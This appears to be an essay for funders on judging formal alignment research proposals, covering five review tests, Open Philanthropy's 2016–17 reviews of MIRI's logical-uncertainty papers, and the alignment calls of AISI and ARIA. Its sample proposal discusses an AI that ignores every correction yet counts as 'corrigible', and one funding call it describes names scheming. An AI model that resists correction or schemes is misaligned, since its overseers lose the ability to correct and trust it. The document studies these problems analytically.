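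A proposal can justify such a redefinition in three ways, and a strong one would use all three. The applicant can list the everyday judgements that the new definition overturns and explain why people got them wrong. They can show that the new definition supports a prediction or general law that the old concept didn't. They can also argue afresh for any practical conclusion that people used to draw from the old word. For example, a law that protects fish doesn't automatically stop protecting whales when zoologists stop classifying whales as fish, because legislators may have meant to protect whatever lives in the sea.

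The applicant behind the sample proposal might argue that an AI shouldn't follow a mistaken correction, so the definition is right to reject the obedient AI. This is partly reasonable, since most of us would want an AI to query an obvious slip. But people want corrigible AI largely as a safeguard for when the AI is wrong and thinks its correctors are wrong. A definition that excuses the AI from accepting corrections it considers mistaken removes that safeguard. It also still accepts the AI that ignores everyone, and no new prediction makes up for that.

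An applicant who can't show that a formal property matches the concept it is named after can choose a plainer name. For example, "Disagreement with the panel never rises" describes the property accurately, and no reader would think it means the AI will let people switch it off.

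## How one funder's reviewers judged formal alignment research

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, which then worked mainly on the mathematics of ideal reasoning. Open Philanthropy found this research unusually hard to judge, so it commissioned a long review and published much of it. Readers can therefore see what experts said about formal alignment research, how the researchers replied, and what happened next.

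### The review and the first grant

MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Four were about logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about statements whose truth you could in principle work out. The fifth was about software that reasons about its own proofs. One of the five was an unfinished draft, and another, logical induction, was a result that MIRI hadn't written up and wanted to keep confidential. Open Philanthropy says it asked for a selection that favoured newer staff because it wanted to know what an additional hire might contribute.

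Open Philanthropy had two of its four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) review each of the four written papers. Two years later, Steinhardt and Lipton complained about spurious theorems. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed logical induction, which MIRI presented to them in person. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

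Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers and advisers different questions on the forms in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016). The outside reviewers had to say what each paper added, whether its argument was sound, how hard it would be for someone else to derive the results, and whether the results helped explain good reasoning. The advisers had to say what obstacle to safe AI the work addressed, whether the obstacle was real, and how the work compared with other approaches. Neither form included a question about whether a paper needed its mathematics or whether its definitions had been tried on an example, though some reviewers raised these points anyway.

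Reviewers gave very different answers to the question about difficulty. One thought that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start immediately on a project like the paper on self-checking proofs. Another thought that any competent graduate student could derive the main results of a different paper in a day or two. But the two advisers who reviewed the paper on self-checking proofs rated its promise as safety research "fairly typical" and "less promising than usual".

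Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, answered the reviews point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016). He attached an email that his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had written before the reviews. In it, Yudkowsky said he expected the techniques that end up in safe AI systems to have very simple cores. He considered it a bad sign when a MIRI solution looked difficult, because he thought this showed where the researchers were still confused.

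Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also concluded, more tentatively, that MIRI's agenda had little potential to reduce risks from AI compared with other research. It likened the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It gave $500,000, after considering $1.5 million a year for two years.

Most of the funder's reasons for giving any money had little to do with the five results. Few people were clearly qualified to judge the work, so the funder thought its own verdict might be wrong. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, expected the money to bring more researchers into the field, and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time on the review.

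### Logical uncertainty and uniform coherence

MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) illustrates logical uncertainty with a choice between two sorting programs. You could find out which is faster on your data by running both, but that would defeat the purpose of choosing. Standard probability theory doesn't help, because it assumes you already know everything that follows from what you know. Under that assumption, "the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7" must have a probability of 0 or 1, although 10% seems sensible if you can't calculate the digit.

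*Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) drew the most instructive objections. It originally called the property it defines "uniform coherence", and most of the reviewers used that name. The paper considers a system that computes for longer in each round and revises its probabilities for mathematical statements. An older standard required only that each probability eventually converge and that the final values obey rules such as the probabilities of a statement and its negation adding up to 1.

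The older standard allows some silly behaviour. Suppose a program f outputs 0 or 1 for each number n, and running f(n) takes much longer than round n allows. The system could give "f(n) = 0" and "f(n) = 1" a probability of 90% each until it has had time to run f(n). It would eventually correct itself about each n, so it would meet the standard. But in every round, its probabilities for the newest case would add up to 180%.

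Uniform coherence forbids this with three conditions:

1. The probability of a contradiction tends to 0.
2. Suppose a fast program can list one statement per round, and each statement provably implies the next. Then the probability that the system gives in round n to the nth statement must settle down to some value.
3. Suppose a fast program can list three statements per round, of which provably exactly one is true. Then the total probability that the system gives in round n to the nth three must tend to 1.

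"Fast" means that the time needed to reach the nth item grows no faster than some fixed power of n. In the example, the three statements are "f(n) = 0", "f(n) = 1" and "neither". Their probabilities must approach a total of 100%, so the system can't keep assigning 90% to each of the first two. Its probabilities have to reflect that the statements exclude each other before it can run the program.

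A uniformly coherent system still needn't assign a probability of 10% to the statement about π. To do so, it would have to learn from frequencies, such as how often similar statements have been true. A companion paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor dealt with that problem separately. MIRI could achieve either property alone, but found the two methods hard to reconcile.

### The objections and MIRI's replies

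None of the reviewers used the five tests, so matching their remarks to the tests is an interpretation. But each test has a close counterpart in the reviews.

The exclusion test corresponds to an adviser's complaint that a uniformly coherent system could be certain of something it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct this with more computation. It could even be certain of something false. Any uniformly coherent system would remain so if its first trillion rounds were changed to give "2 + 2 = 5" a probability of 1, because all three conditions concern limits, which don't depend on any finite number of rounds. The definition rules out ignoring certain patterns forever, but it guarantees nothing about a system that has to act by a deadline.

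Soares replied that he saw the research as using simple models to fill the most basic gaps in our understanding of good reasoning, and that he wasn't aiming for perfection. This is a reason to study the limit first, but it doesn't answer the objection.

An outside reviewer asked why these were the "right" properties, a question close to the matching test. They saw no reason to care about sequences in which each statement implies the next, or to expect real decision makers' approximations to behave like this. Garrabrant and colleagues do use the condition to prove that in an endless list of mutually exclusive statements, the probability of the newest one tends to 0, but that shows only that the condition is useful inside the theory.

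Soares came closest to addressing this in an exchange with an adviser, who had noted that probability theory forces a 0 or 1 on provable statements only if the probabilities have to respect logic. Soares agreed that you could call one variable "φ" and another "not φ" and leave them unrelated, because "the variable names are only labels". But such probabilities wouldn't help anyone reason about logic. This explains why a definition needs some logical conditions, but not why it needs these particular ones.

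The second outside reviewer wanted natural examples in which the new algorithm gave sensible probabilities and older ones didn't, which amounts to asking for a toy case. Soares conceded that the lack of examples was a weakness. The obvious example would have been the digit of π, but the paper says uniform coherence may not be enough there.

Soares made a more technical argument. Ordinary arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, and some earlier methods treat them as independent. If each axiom had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that 100 of them were all true would be about 0.003%, and the chance for the whole infinite set would be 0. A system using such a method can't reason from the assumption that arithmetic is true, but the new algorithm can.

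Running even a small example would be hard. The first outside reviewer noted that the algorithm's running time is doubly exponential. If round n took 2^(2ⁿ) steps, round 10 would take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Soares answered that existing theories of ideal induction can't be computed at all, so a computable method was progress.

An adviser applied something much like the deletion test to the companion paper, restating its results as the assumption that a method which predicts short computations well also predicts long ones well. "At a high level this is already obvious," the adviser wrote.

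This summary leaves out the difficulty of correlated outcomes. Suppose outcomes arrive in batches of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. A single coin toss decides every outcome in a batch, and the forecaster sees none of them until the batch ends. The best forecast for a new batch is always 50%. But if the batch of 1,000 was all 1s, the rule "always predict 1" has been right at least 1,000 times out of 1,111. A standard method that adds up past errors will favor this rule, even though a fresh toss decides the next batch. The companion paper's algorithm compares forecasters only on outcomes that are independent of one another, such as one from each batch.

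Soares cited an example of this kind when the other outside reviewer asked why the paper hadn't used the simplest standard method. He thought the result was less trivial than that reviewer had recognised, but still not very large. The adviser's summary fairly described the paper's strong main assumption but left out the part that needed mathematics.

Finally, an adviser raised something like the dependence test, observing that neither the coherence paper nor MIRI's post about it explained how the work would make AI safer. Soares replied that any general AI will have to reason about questions it has no time to work out, and he doubted people could make this reasoning reliable without a principled theory of it. *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* attributes the disagreement with the funder partly to a similar worry, that machine learning as it stood lacked the theory needed for alignment. These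 are reasons to study logical uncertainty, but they don't show that anyone needs uniform coherence in particular.

Soares also gave a more specific use. He agreed that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own, but said the interesting part was the tension between them, since attempts to combine their advantages had led to logical induction. MIRI had already asked in April 2016 whether one algorithm could have both properties, and an adviser wrote that the conflict between the two might lead to something more exciting. But the reviewers assessed each paper separately, and a result can easily look unused if its value depends on its conflict with another.

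### Errors in a proof

One outside reviewer found several problems in the proof of the companion paper's main theorem. The proof used a rule that limits the chance of a random total reaching a given level. The rule holds only for a level fixed in advance, but the proof applied it to a random one. If the level were the total itself, for example, the total would always reach it, so the chance would be 1 even if the rule seemed to give a smaller limit. Coretto found a similar error in a textbook proof.

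The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares called it "a bit lax" and said that Taylor had published clarifications on two of the other problems. He didn't mention the random level in his reply. Even a correct proof would not have answered the adviser's objection that the result was obvious.

### MIRI's forecasts of the reviews

Before the reviews, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers but warned that he hadn't thought hard about the numbers.

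| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | Actual response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-checking proofs | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressed |
| Unfinished draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers |
| Uniform coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| Companion paper | 35% | 57% | 8% | Mostly negative |

He also predicted some of the reasons. He thought most reviewers of the coherence paper would accept the mathematics, doubt that it was hard, and not quite understand what problem it solved, which fairly describes the first outside review. His clearest mistakes were giving the paper on self-checking proofs only a 10% chance of a good review and saying he would be "quite surprised" if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

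Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI expected reviewers to be unimpressed without much more discussion, whether or not MIRI had made real progress. If so, the poor reviews were weak evidence against MIRI. But this defence would fit almost any set of poor reviews, so it gives no reason to think MIRI had made progress. An outside reviewer also praised the paper on self-checking proofs without any such discussion, which makes the defence harder to accept.

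### Logical induction and the second grant

MIRI released *Logical Induction* (2016) that September. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. The system's probability for the statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share. The system is a "logical inductor" if, roughly, no fast trading program with limited risk can make unlimited profits from it.

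This condition covers both properties that MIRI had struggled to combine. Suppose the system keeps pricing a statement and its opposite at 60 cents each. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 and will owe $1, so it gains 20 cents every time. Now suppose the system keeps charging 30 cents for "this digit of π is a 7" when it can't yet calculate the digit. If one digit in ten is a 7, a trader that sells these shares gains an average of about 20 cents on each. To prevent unlimited losses, the system has to bring the first two prices to a total of about $1 and the third to about 10 cents.

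The new condition still allows certainty about a false statement at any finite time. A trader can make only a limited profit in a limited number of days, so a logical inductor could price "2 + 2 = 5" at $1 for the first trillion days. The adviser's objection to uniform coherence therefore also applies to the new condition.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to MIRI of $3.75 million over three years. An outstanding machine learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had given it a very positive review of logical induction, and it hadn't previously found anyone of similar standing who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made several more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement. MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* puts the new funding at $1.25 million a year, half of a conservative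 estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend. That is not far below the $1.5 million a year that Open Philanthropy had decided against in 2016.

The funder was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinions. It had become more confident only that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The funder didn't say in its announcement what the new reviewer liked about logical induction, so we can't tell whether the review answered any of the earlier objections.

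### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Dewey published his own assessment of this type of research in 2017. He described its aim as a complete and principled account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions. He gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI if it matured while little other alignment work was done. He lowered this to about 10% after allowing for other approaches, especially training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of.

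One of Dewey's reasons was that he had looked for a case in which someone had used a complete set of axioms for an AI system to predict, explain or fix a problem in it, and had found none. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but he considered this a much weaker argument for the work. Soares replied that AIXI's influence was limited partly because it combined ideas the field was already using. He thought the works of Bayes, Turing and Shannon were better examples of useful basic theory.

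Dewey also considered whether AI researchers were ignoring good work because MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unfamiliar style. He believed something like this had happened to MIRI's work on decision theory, which he rated highly but few professional philosophers had taken up. He doubted this explained the response to the rest of the agenda, because the advisers had discussed that work at length and seemed to understand it.

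Even so, Dewey wanted somebody to fund at least some of this research, because other funders were likely to neglect it and he thought a 10% chance of success was worth funding. He was ambivalent about funding more of it than MIRI was already doing.

### The research by 2026

MIRI later dropped the agenda. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* announced that MIRI was parting ways with its agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant. In the comments, someone speaking for MIRI explained that its leaders didn't have enough hope in the research to keep supporting it, though the commenter was still glad it existed. Another commenter reported that a new network had applied for funding for several former team members but had received relatively little.

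Theorists still use the ideas. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents logical induction as one way for an agent to judge how likely another agent is to cooperate before it can prove the answer. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It treats a model's probabilities as prices and measures the guaranteed profit a trader could make from their inconsistencies. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) shows that various natural ways of assigning probabilities to statements in a language that includes arithmetic produce probabilities that no computer can calculate. This helps explain why MIRI settled for approximations.

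In 2016, the advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the most capable AI systems are based on deep learning, so this reservation looks stronger.

### The objections in hindsight

Most of the objections have held up as judgements of the two papers. Soares himself agreed with nearly all of one of the harshest reviews, the second outside review of the companion paper. But that reviewer also expected the methods and results to lead to no significant future work. This prediction was wrong within months, if we accept MIRI's account of where logical induction came from and count logical induction as significant. A reviewer who uses the dependence test could make the same mistake by tracing each paper's results separately.

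The objection about finite time was correct, but reviewers couldn't have used it to predict which work an expert would admire, because it applies equally to logical induction. A reviewer who finds that a definition has no finite-time guarantees can conclude that nobody should rely on it for them, but the definition may still be a useful step toward a better one.

One case can't show how often the tests mislead. These reviewers were experts reading mostly finished papers, and they weren't following the tests. There is no agreed measure of how much the research has contributed to AI safety, so we can't say whether the 2016 grant was too small or too large. To estimate error rates, a funder would have to apply the tests to many proposals and follow both the rejected and the successful ones. This is difficult because rejected applicants often can't do the work without funding. We know about the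 mistake over future use only because MIRI had already found logical induction when the reviewers were reading the two papers that led to it.

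## Putting the tests together in a review

A reviewer with twenty proposals to read can't run every test on every definition, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take a few minutes and save the slow ones for formalism that the project depends on.

### A working order

The times in this table are guesses for a short proposal with one main theorem.

| Test | Time | What the reviewer can do alone | What only the applicant can supply |
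|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dependence | 10 minutes | Trace each result to the work plan | What they would do if the result were false |
| 2. Matching | 10 minutes | Look for counterexamples to the definitions | The bridging claim, if the proposal omits it |
| 3. Exclusion | 15 minutes | Look for functions and constants left open | How and when they will fix them |
| 4. Deletion | 30 minutes | All of it, with enough mathematics | Usually nothing |
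| 5. Toy case | An hour or more | The calculation, if every symbol has a value | Any missing values |

The dependence test comes first because a fault in a passage hardly matters if nothing relies on the passage. But reviewers should trace related results together. In 2016, reviewers who judged two MIRI papers separately didn't foresee what would come from combining them.

Missing information in a proposal can keep a reviewer from completing most of the other tests. For instance, a reviewer can see that the sample proposal doesn't specify the distance d, but can't know which distance the applicant had in mind.

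### Questions for an application form

A funder can save time by putting the questions to applicants at the start, in the same order:

1. Which task in your work plan would you change if your main formal result turned out to be false?
2. Choose a formal term that also has an everyday meaning. Describe a case where your definition and the everyday meaning disagree, and explain why your project can tolerate the difference.
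3. What could you observe or prove that would show your main formal claim to be wrong? List any function or constant you haven't specified yet.
4. State the result in ordinary language, without symbols. What would a reader lose if you gave only this version?
5. Give the smallest interesting example in which every symbol has a value, and work out the result. Then give an example in which it fails.

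A hundred words should be enough for each answer. Applicants with no formalism should be able to skip the page without losing marks, or some will add a theorem just to fill it. "We don't know yet, and this is how we will find out" should also count as an answer, since early theoretical work often begins without a good definition.

### What the results suggest

| Pattern of results | Suggested response |
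|---|---|
| Nothing depends on the formalism, and the plan makes sense without it | Cut the formalism and judge the rest |
| The argument needs the claim but not the symbols | Cut the symbols, or keep them as shorthand with no credit for rigour |
| The plan needs the formalism, but a quantity is undefined or a name promises too much | Ask the applicant to repair it before the decision |
| The claim is clear and would matter if true, but nobody has worked a natural example | Fund a small first stage that ends with one |
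| The plan rests on a claim that rules nothing out, and the applicant can't repair it when asked | Decline |
| The formalism passes all five tests | Judge the project on its importance, cost and team |

Only one of these patterns leads to a refusal, and only when the plan depends on the faulty formalism and the applicant has had a chance to reply. A proposal can pass every test and still address a question that nobody needs answered.

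### The sample proposal, before and after

The sample proposal does badly on all five tests:

- Dependence: no task uses M(t), the definition of "corrigible" or Theorem 1.
- Matching: an AI that ignores every correction counts as corrigible.
- Exclusion: with d left open, the claim forbids almost nothing.
- Deletion: Theorem 1 fits in one plain sentence.
- Toy case: nobody can calculate d(H, A_t). If the reviewer supplies a distance, an AI that treats similar requests alike can break the theorem's condition.

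The first row of the table would have us cut the formalism, but that leaves only a year of weekly corrections with nothing measured. The reviewer would do better to ask for a repair, which might look like this:

> Let M(t) be the share of 10,000 preset two-option questions on which the model and a human panel disagree after t weekly corrections. The panel answers once, before the project starts, and each correction uses a batch of other questions. M(0) is 0.30, and the goal is 0.01. Before the first weekly correction, we run Experiment 1 on a copy of the model, using 100 groups of three similar requests. The copy answers every request, but the panel would refuse one in each group. We correct the copy on that one, then count the groups in which it refuses all three. If there are more than 20, we change how we give corrections. In the first month, we make four weekly corrections and let c be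 the largest of the four ratios M(t+1)/M(t). If no later ratio exceeds c, then M(4+n) ≤ cⁿ·M(4), so we plan the smallest number n of further corrections for which cⁿ·M(4) ≤ 0.01. If there is no such n, or it is above 48, we stop and look for a better method. If any weekly correction raises M by more than 0.005, a margin that allows for noise, we pause and look for side effects like those in Experiment 1.

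Suppose that M falls from 0.300 to 0.246, 0.209, 0.170 and 0.143 in the first month. The largest ratio between consecutive values is 0.209/0.246, or about 0.85. At that ratio, 17 more corrections would reduce M to about 0.009 (0.85¹⁷ × 0.143), while 16 would leave it at about 0.011, so the applicant plans 17. The project would then need 21 weeks of corrections instead of 52.

The formula now determines the schedule, and evidence from any later week could show that c was too optimistic. The proposal no longer uses the word "corrigible", and the applicant looks for the most likely failure before spending a year on corrections.

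The repaired project is much more modest, because it studies how well corrections carry over to new questions and no longer claims to measure human values. A funder might reasonably decide that it isn't worth funding for a year.

### What funders ask for

None of the funders described here uses a form like the one above, but some of their questions come close.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports first-round funding of over £27 million for more than 60 projects and says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026. Applicants began with an expression of interest. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave them 500 words to describe the problem, their solution and its novelty, and another 500 for deliverables and a timeline.

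AISI judged whether each proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. A proposal had to meet all five criteria. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) states no preference between theory and experiment. The "actionable" criterion partly covers the dependence test, because applicants had to describe tangible outputs and how others would use them. But a proposal with a useful experiment could meet this requirement even if its theorem went unused.

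Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI. That would be a good time to work through a toy case. AISI kept sponsors off the final funding panel to avoid "advocacy bias" towards proposals they had helped to improve.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, has asked more directly about formalism. Its Safeguarded AI programme develops mathematical guarantees for AI systems. For the programme's theory call, *Safeguarded AI* (2024) told applicants to define their problem with several formal criteria that could in principle be written in a proof assistant such as Lean. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Clarification questions* explained that this meant stating the theorems they hoped to prove. Applicants also had to identify which criteria earlier work failed to meet and compare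 two or three approaches. ARIA suggested giving roughly equal space to the criteria, the proposed ideas and the alternatives.

ARIA also ran a version of the dependence test. It required each project to tackle a problem that the best plan for the whole theory programme might well need to solve. It planned to use a confidential survey twice a year to help find out whether other funded teams were using a project's outputs. Teams that discovered their problem statement wasn't quite right could change course after discussing it. ARIA funded the work in phases, with up to £3.5 million for the first.

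In 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for software whose security rests on machine-checked proofs. The call covers cybersecurity, not alignment theory, but ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) contains the clearest matching question in any of these calls. Teams must explain how they will ensure that the claim they prove is the one that matters in practice. They must also list the exact properties they will prove and the assumptions that would remain. ARIA rules out projects with vague or inflated claims.

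One of ARIA's example projects is a system that sends every output of an AI through a series of safety checks. The proof would show that no output can skip the checks but, as ARIA points out, not that the checks are any good. The claim "provably safe output" would therefore fail the matching test, while "no output skips the checks" would pass.

ARIA also plans to pay an independent team to attack each system, which is a more expensive way to look for cases where a claim fails. In each eight-week cycle, the builders have six weeks to build and verify a component, the attackers have one week to try to break it, and the last week is for reviewing the results and the next target.

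In 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced a $40 million call for technical safety research, with applications starting with a 300-word expression of interest. It invited theory that could explain why models generalise well or badly, or how likely they are to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. It set a high bar for purely conceptual work. Anyone proposing a new agenda for aligning superintelligence had to link the theory to a specific danger by explaining how the agenda would avoid or reduce scheming.

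The guide to this call also shows how to define a term by its borderline cases. Open Philanthropy wanted research on "competent violations", in which a model skilfully pursues a goal that its developers tried to forbid. It excluded hallucinations, misunderstandings and honest mistakes. Applicants could define their own terms in the same way.

The next table compares the calls with the five questions. It covers only what the funders published, and reviewers may well have asked more in private.

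| Question | AISI | ARIA, 2024 | ARIA, 2026 | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anything depend on it? | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Does it match the concept? | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Does it rule anything out? | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Does it survive in plain words? | No | No | No | No |
| Does it work on a toy case? | No | No | Partly | No |

Most applicants could therefore win money without ever showing a worked example or a version of the argument without symbols.

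### Why a failed test should prompt a question

Suppose that 30 of 100 proposals contain decorative formalism, and that a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 20% of the other 70. It flags 24 decorative proposals and 14 sound ones, so 37% of the 38 flagged proposals are sound. If only 10 of the 100 were decorative, the test would flag 8 of them and 18 sound ones, so most of the flagged proposals would be sound.

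If one failure is enough to reject a proposal, using several tests increases the chance of rejecting a sound one. If each of the five tests wrongly flags 20% of sound proposals, and their errors are independent, a sound proposal has only a 33% chance of passing them all. In practice more sound proposals would pass, because the errors would overlap. A reviewer who misreads a definition, for example, will probably get several tests wrong.

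All these rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones. But asking an applicant a question does less harm than wrongly rejecting a proposal. A 15-minute call with each of the 38 flagged applicants would take nine and a half hours, which a funder could divide among several reviewers. Even the 24 correct warnings aren't reasons to decline, since a good project may contain a theorem it doesn't need.

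Lipton and Steinhardt give a famous example of good work with superfluous parts. The 2012 paper that made neural networks the leading method for recognising images combined several techniques without testing them separately, and researchers later found some were unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt think the results were so important, and the experiments so expensive, that waiting for the extra tests may not have been worthwhile. They offer their own standards as strong heuristics, and would rather see an idea published than lost because it breaks one. Reviewers could treat the five tests the same way.

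### Heaviside and useful mathematics without proofs

A reviewer should also not treat a lack of rigour as a sign of decoration. In the 1880s and 1890s the English engineer Oliver Heaviside treated the operation of taking a rate of change as if it were a number, p. He couldn't fully justify this method, but he used it to solve equations for circuits and telegraph cables.

Suppose someone closes a switch at time 0, and the current y then obeys dy/dt + y = 1, starting from y = 0. Heaviside would write this as (p + 1)y = 1, divide by p + 1, and expand the result:

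y = 1/(1 + p) = 1/p − 1/p² + 1/p³ − ...

If p means taking the rate of change, 1/p should mean the reverse, adding up from time 0. Applying 1/p repeatedly to the constant 1 gives t, then t²/2, then t³/6. So y = t − t²/2 + t³/6 − ..., which is 1 − e^(−t), the correct answer.

But ordinary algebra also allows the expansion 1 − p + p² − .... The rate of change of a constant is 0, so this version gives y = 1. The actual current starts at 0 and approaches 1 but never reaches it. Heaviside had to rely on experience and on checking his answers to know which expansion to trust. In 1894 the Royal Society rejected the third part of his paper on these methods after the mathematician William Burnside refereed it. Mathematicians later made the method rigorous, largely by using the Laplace transform, which turns such equations into algebra by clear rules.

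Heaviside's method would have passed all five tests. It predicted a definite current at each moment, which an experiment could contradict. Engineers needed those numbers, and nobody could have obtained them from the prose alone. The small example above works, and p has a clear meaning. A proof would still have been valuable, because engineers could have learned from it when the method fails. If an alignment researcher offered a similar method, a reviewer could ask for a list of known failures and a plan to find out what they have in common.

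### Applicants who write to the tests

Once applicants know the questions, some will write whatever seems likely to satisfy a reviewer, and a language model can produce such answers in seconds. An applicant might name a refuting outcome that would never happen, such as a model that disagrees with the panel on all 10,000 questions. Others might choose a toy case in which the theorem can't fail, or add a sentence claiming that the work plan depends on the theorem.

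Some answers are harder to fake than others. Anyone can check the arithmetic in a toy case, and even an applicant who adds one just to please the reviewer has to give every symbol a value, which improves the proposal. A promise about what the applicant would do if a theorem failed is much easier to invent, because nobody can check it until the project is under way.

Live questioning can help reviewers assess these promises. In 2024 ARIA told shortlisted theory applicants that they would meet the Programme Director to discuss critical questions before the final choice, and in 2026 it said shortlisted applicants might be invited to do so. STOC's requirement that a human author explain each paper on video has a similar purpose, but a recording doesn't let reviewers ask follow-up questions.

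The best questions change something in the proposal. A reviewer of the repaired sample might ask, "Suppose M(4) is still 0.143, but the largest ratio is 0.97. What do you do in week five?" The formula now requires 88 more corrections but the plan allows 48, so the applicant should stop and look for a better method. Someone who understands the schedule can work this out in a minute or two, while someone who copied it from a language model may not see why the changed number matters.

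Interviews favour people who speak confidently and think quickly, and people working in their first language. An applicant on a video call may be reading answers from a screen. Sending the changed example an hour beforehand would be fairer to nervous applicants, but it would give everyone time to consult an AI. AISI's weeks of work with a sponsor are probably harder to fake than one call, but they take far more of an expert's time.

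Reviewers can also apply these tests too mechanically. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that overworked reviewers may fall back on a checklist and reward formulaic papers over more creative ones that don't fit the template. A form with five questions could easily have this effect if reviewers just counted the good answers.

Lipton and Steinhardt suggest a question that is a useful guard against this: "Might I have accepted this paper if the authors had done a worse job?" They imagine one paper with a simple idea that improves performance and two ideas that failed, and another that combines three ideas for the same improvement without testing them separately. They think the first deserves more credit, although the second may look more impressive.

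The two versions of the sample proposal raise the same problem. The repaired version sets a definite goal that the project could miss and begins with an experiment that might go badly. The original mentions no weaknesses because the applicant left d unspecified and never looked for any. Scoring the original higher rewards the applicant for doing less work.

### What AI can check for a reviewer

AI is most useful to reviewers when they can verify what it produces, as they can with a proof in Lean. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark that tested off-the-shelf language models on writing provably correct programs from 12,504 formal specifications. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though these rates are probably out of date.

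Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, argues that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on specifications and assumptions, which people need to audit carefully. ARIA is therefore funding tools that help them find edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. A reviewer would need much the same tools for the exclusion and matching tests.

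There is less evidence on proofs written in ordinary prose. SPOT, a 2025 benchmark, contained 83 published papers with known errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and about 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. A current model would probably do much better, but a reviewer should still expect some false alarms.

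Authors may be better placed than reviewers to deal with mistaken criticisms from an AI check. Before the deadline for STOC's 2026 conference, Google offered to check authors' papers with its Gemini model. Of those who answered a survey, 97% found the feedback helpful. They knew their proofs well enough to dismiss the mistaken criticisms, which a reviewer might have spent an afternoon checking. A funder could ask applicants to run such a check and report any serious problem it found.

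Reviewers should ask an AI for examples rather than a verdict. A verdict such as "This framework appears rigorous" is hard to verify, but anyone can check a counterexample, such as a hypothetical system that meets the definition of "corrigible" while ignoring every correction. The AI could also write the plain-language version, draw the first set of dependence arrows, or run the ten-question toy case thousands of times with different side effects. The reviewer would still have to decide whether the examples matter to the project.

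Confidentiality rules may limit which tests a reviewer can run. The US National Institutes of Health, for example, forbids its reviewers from putting applications into generative AI tools. A reviewer under such a rule can still run the first four tests by hand in about an hour.
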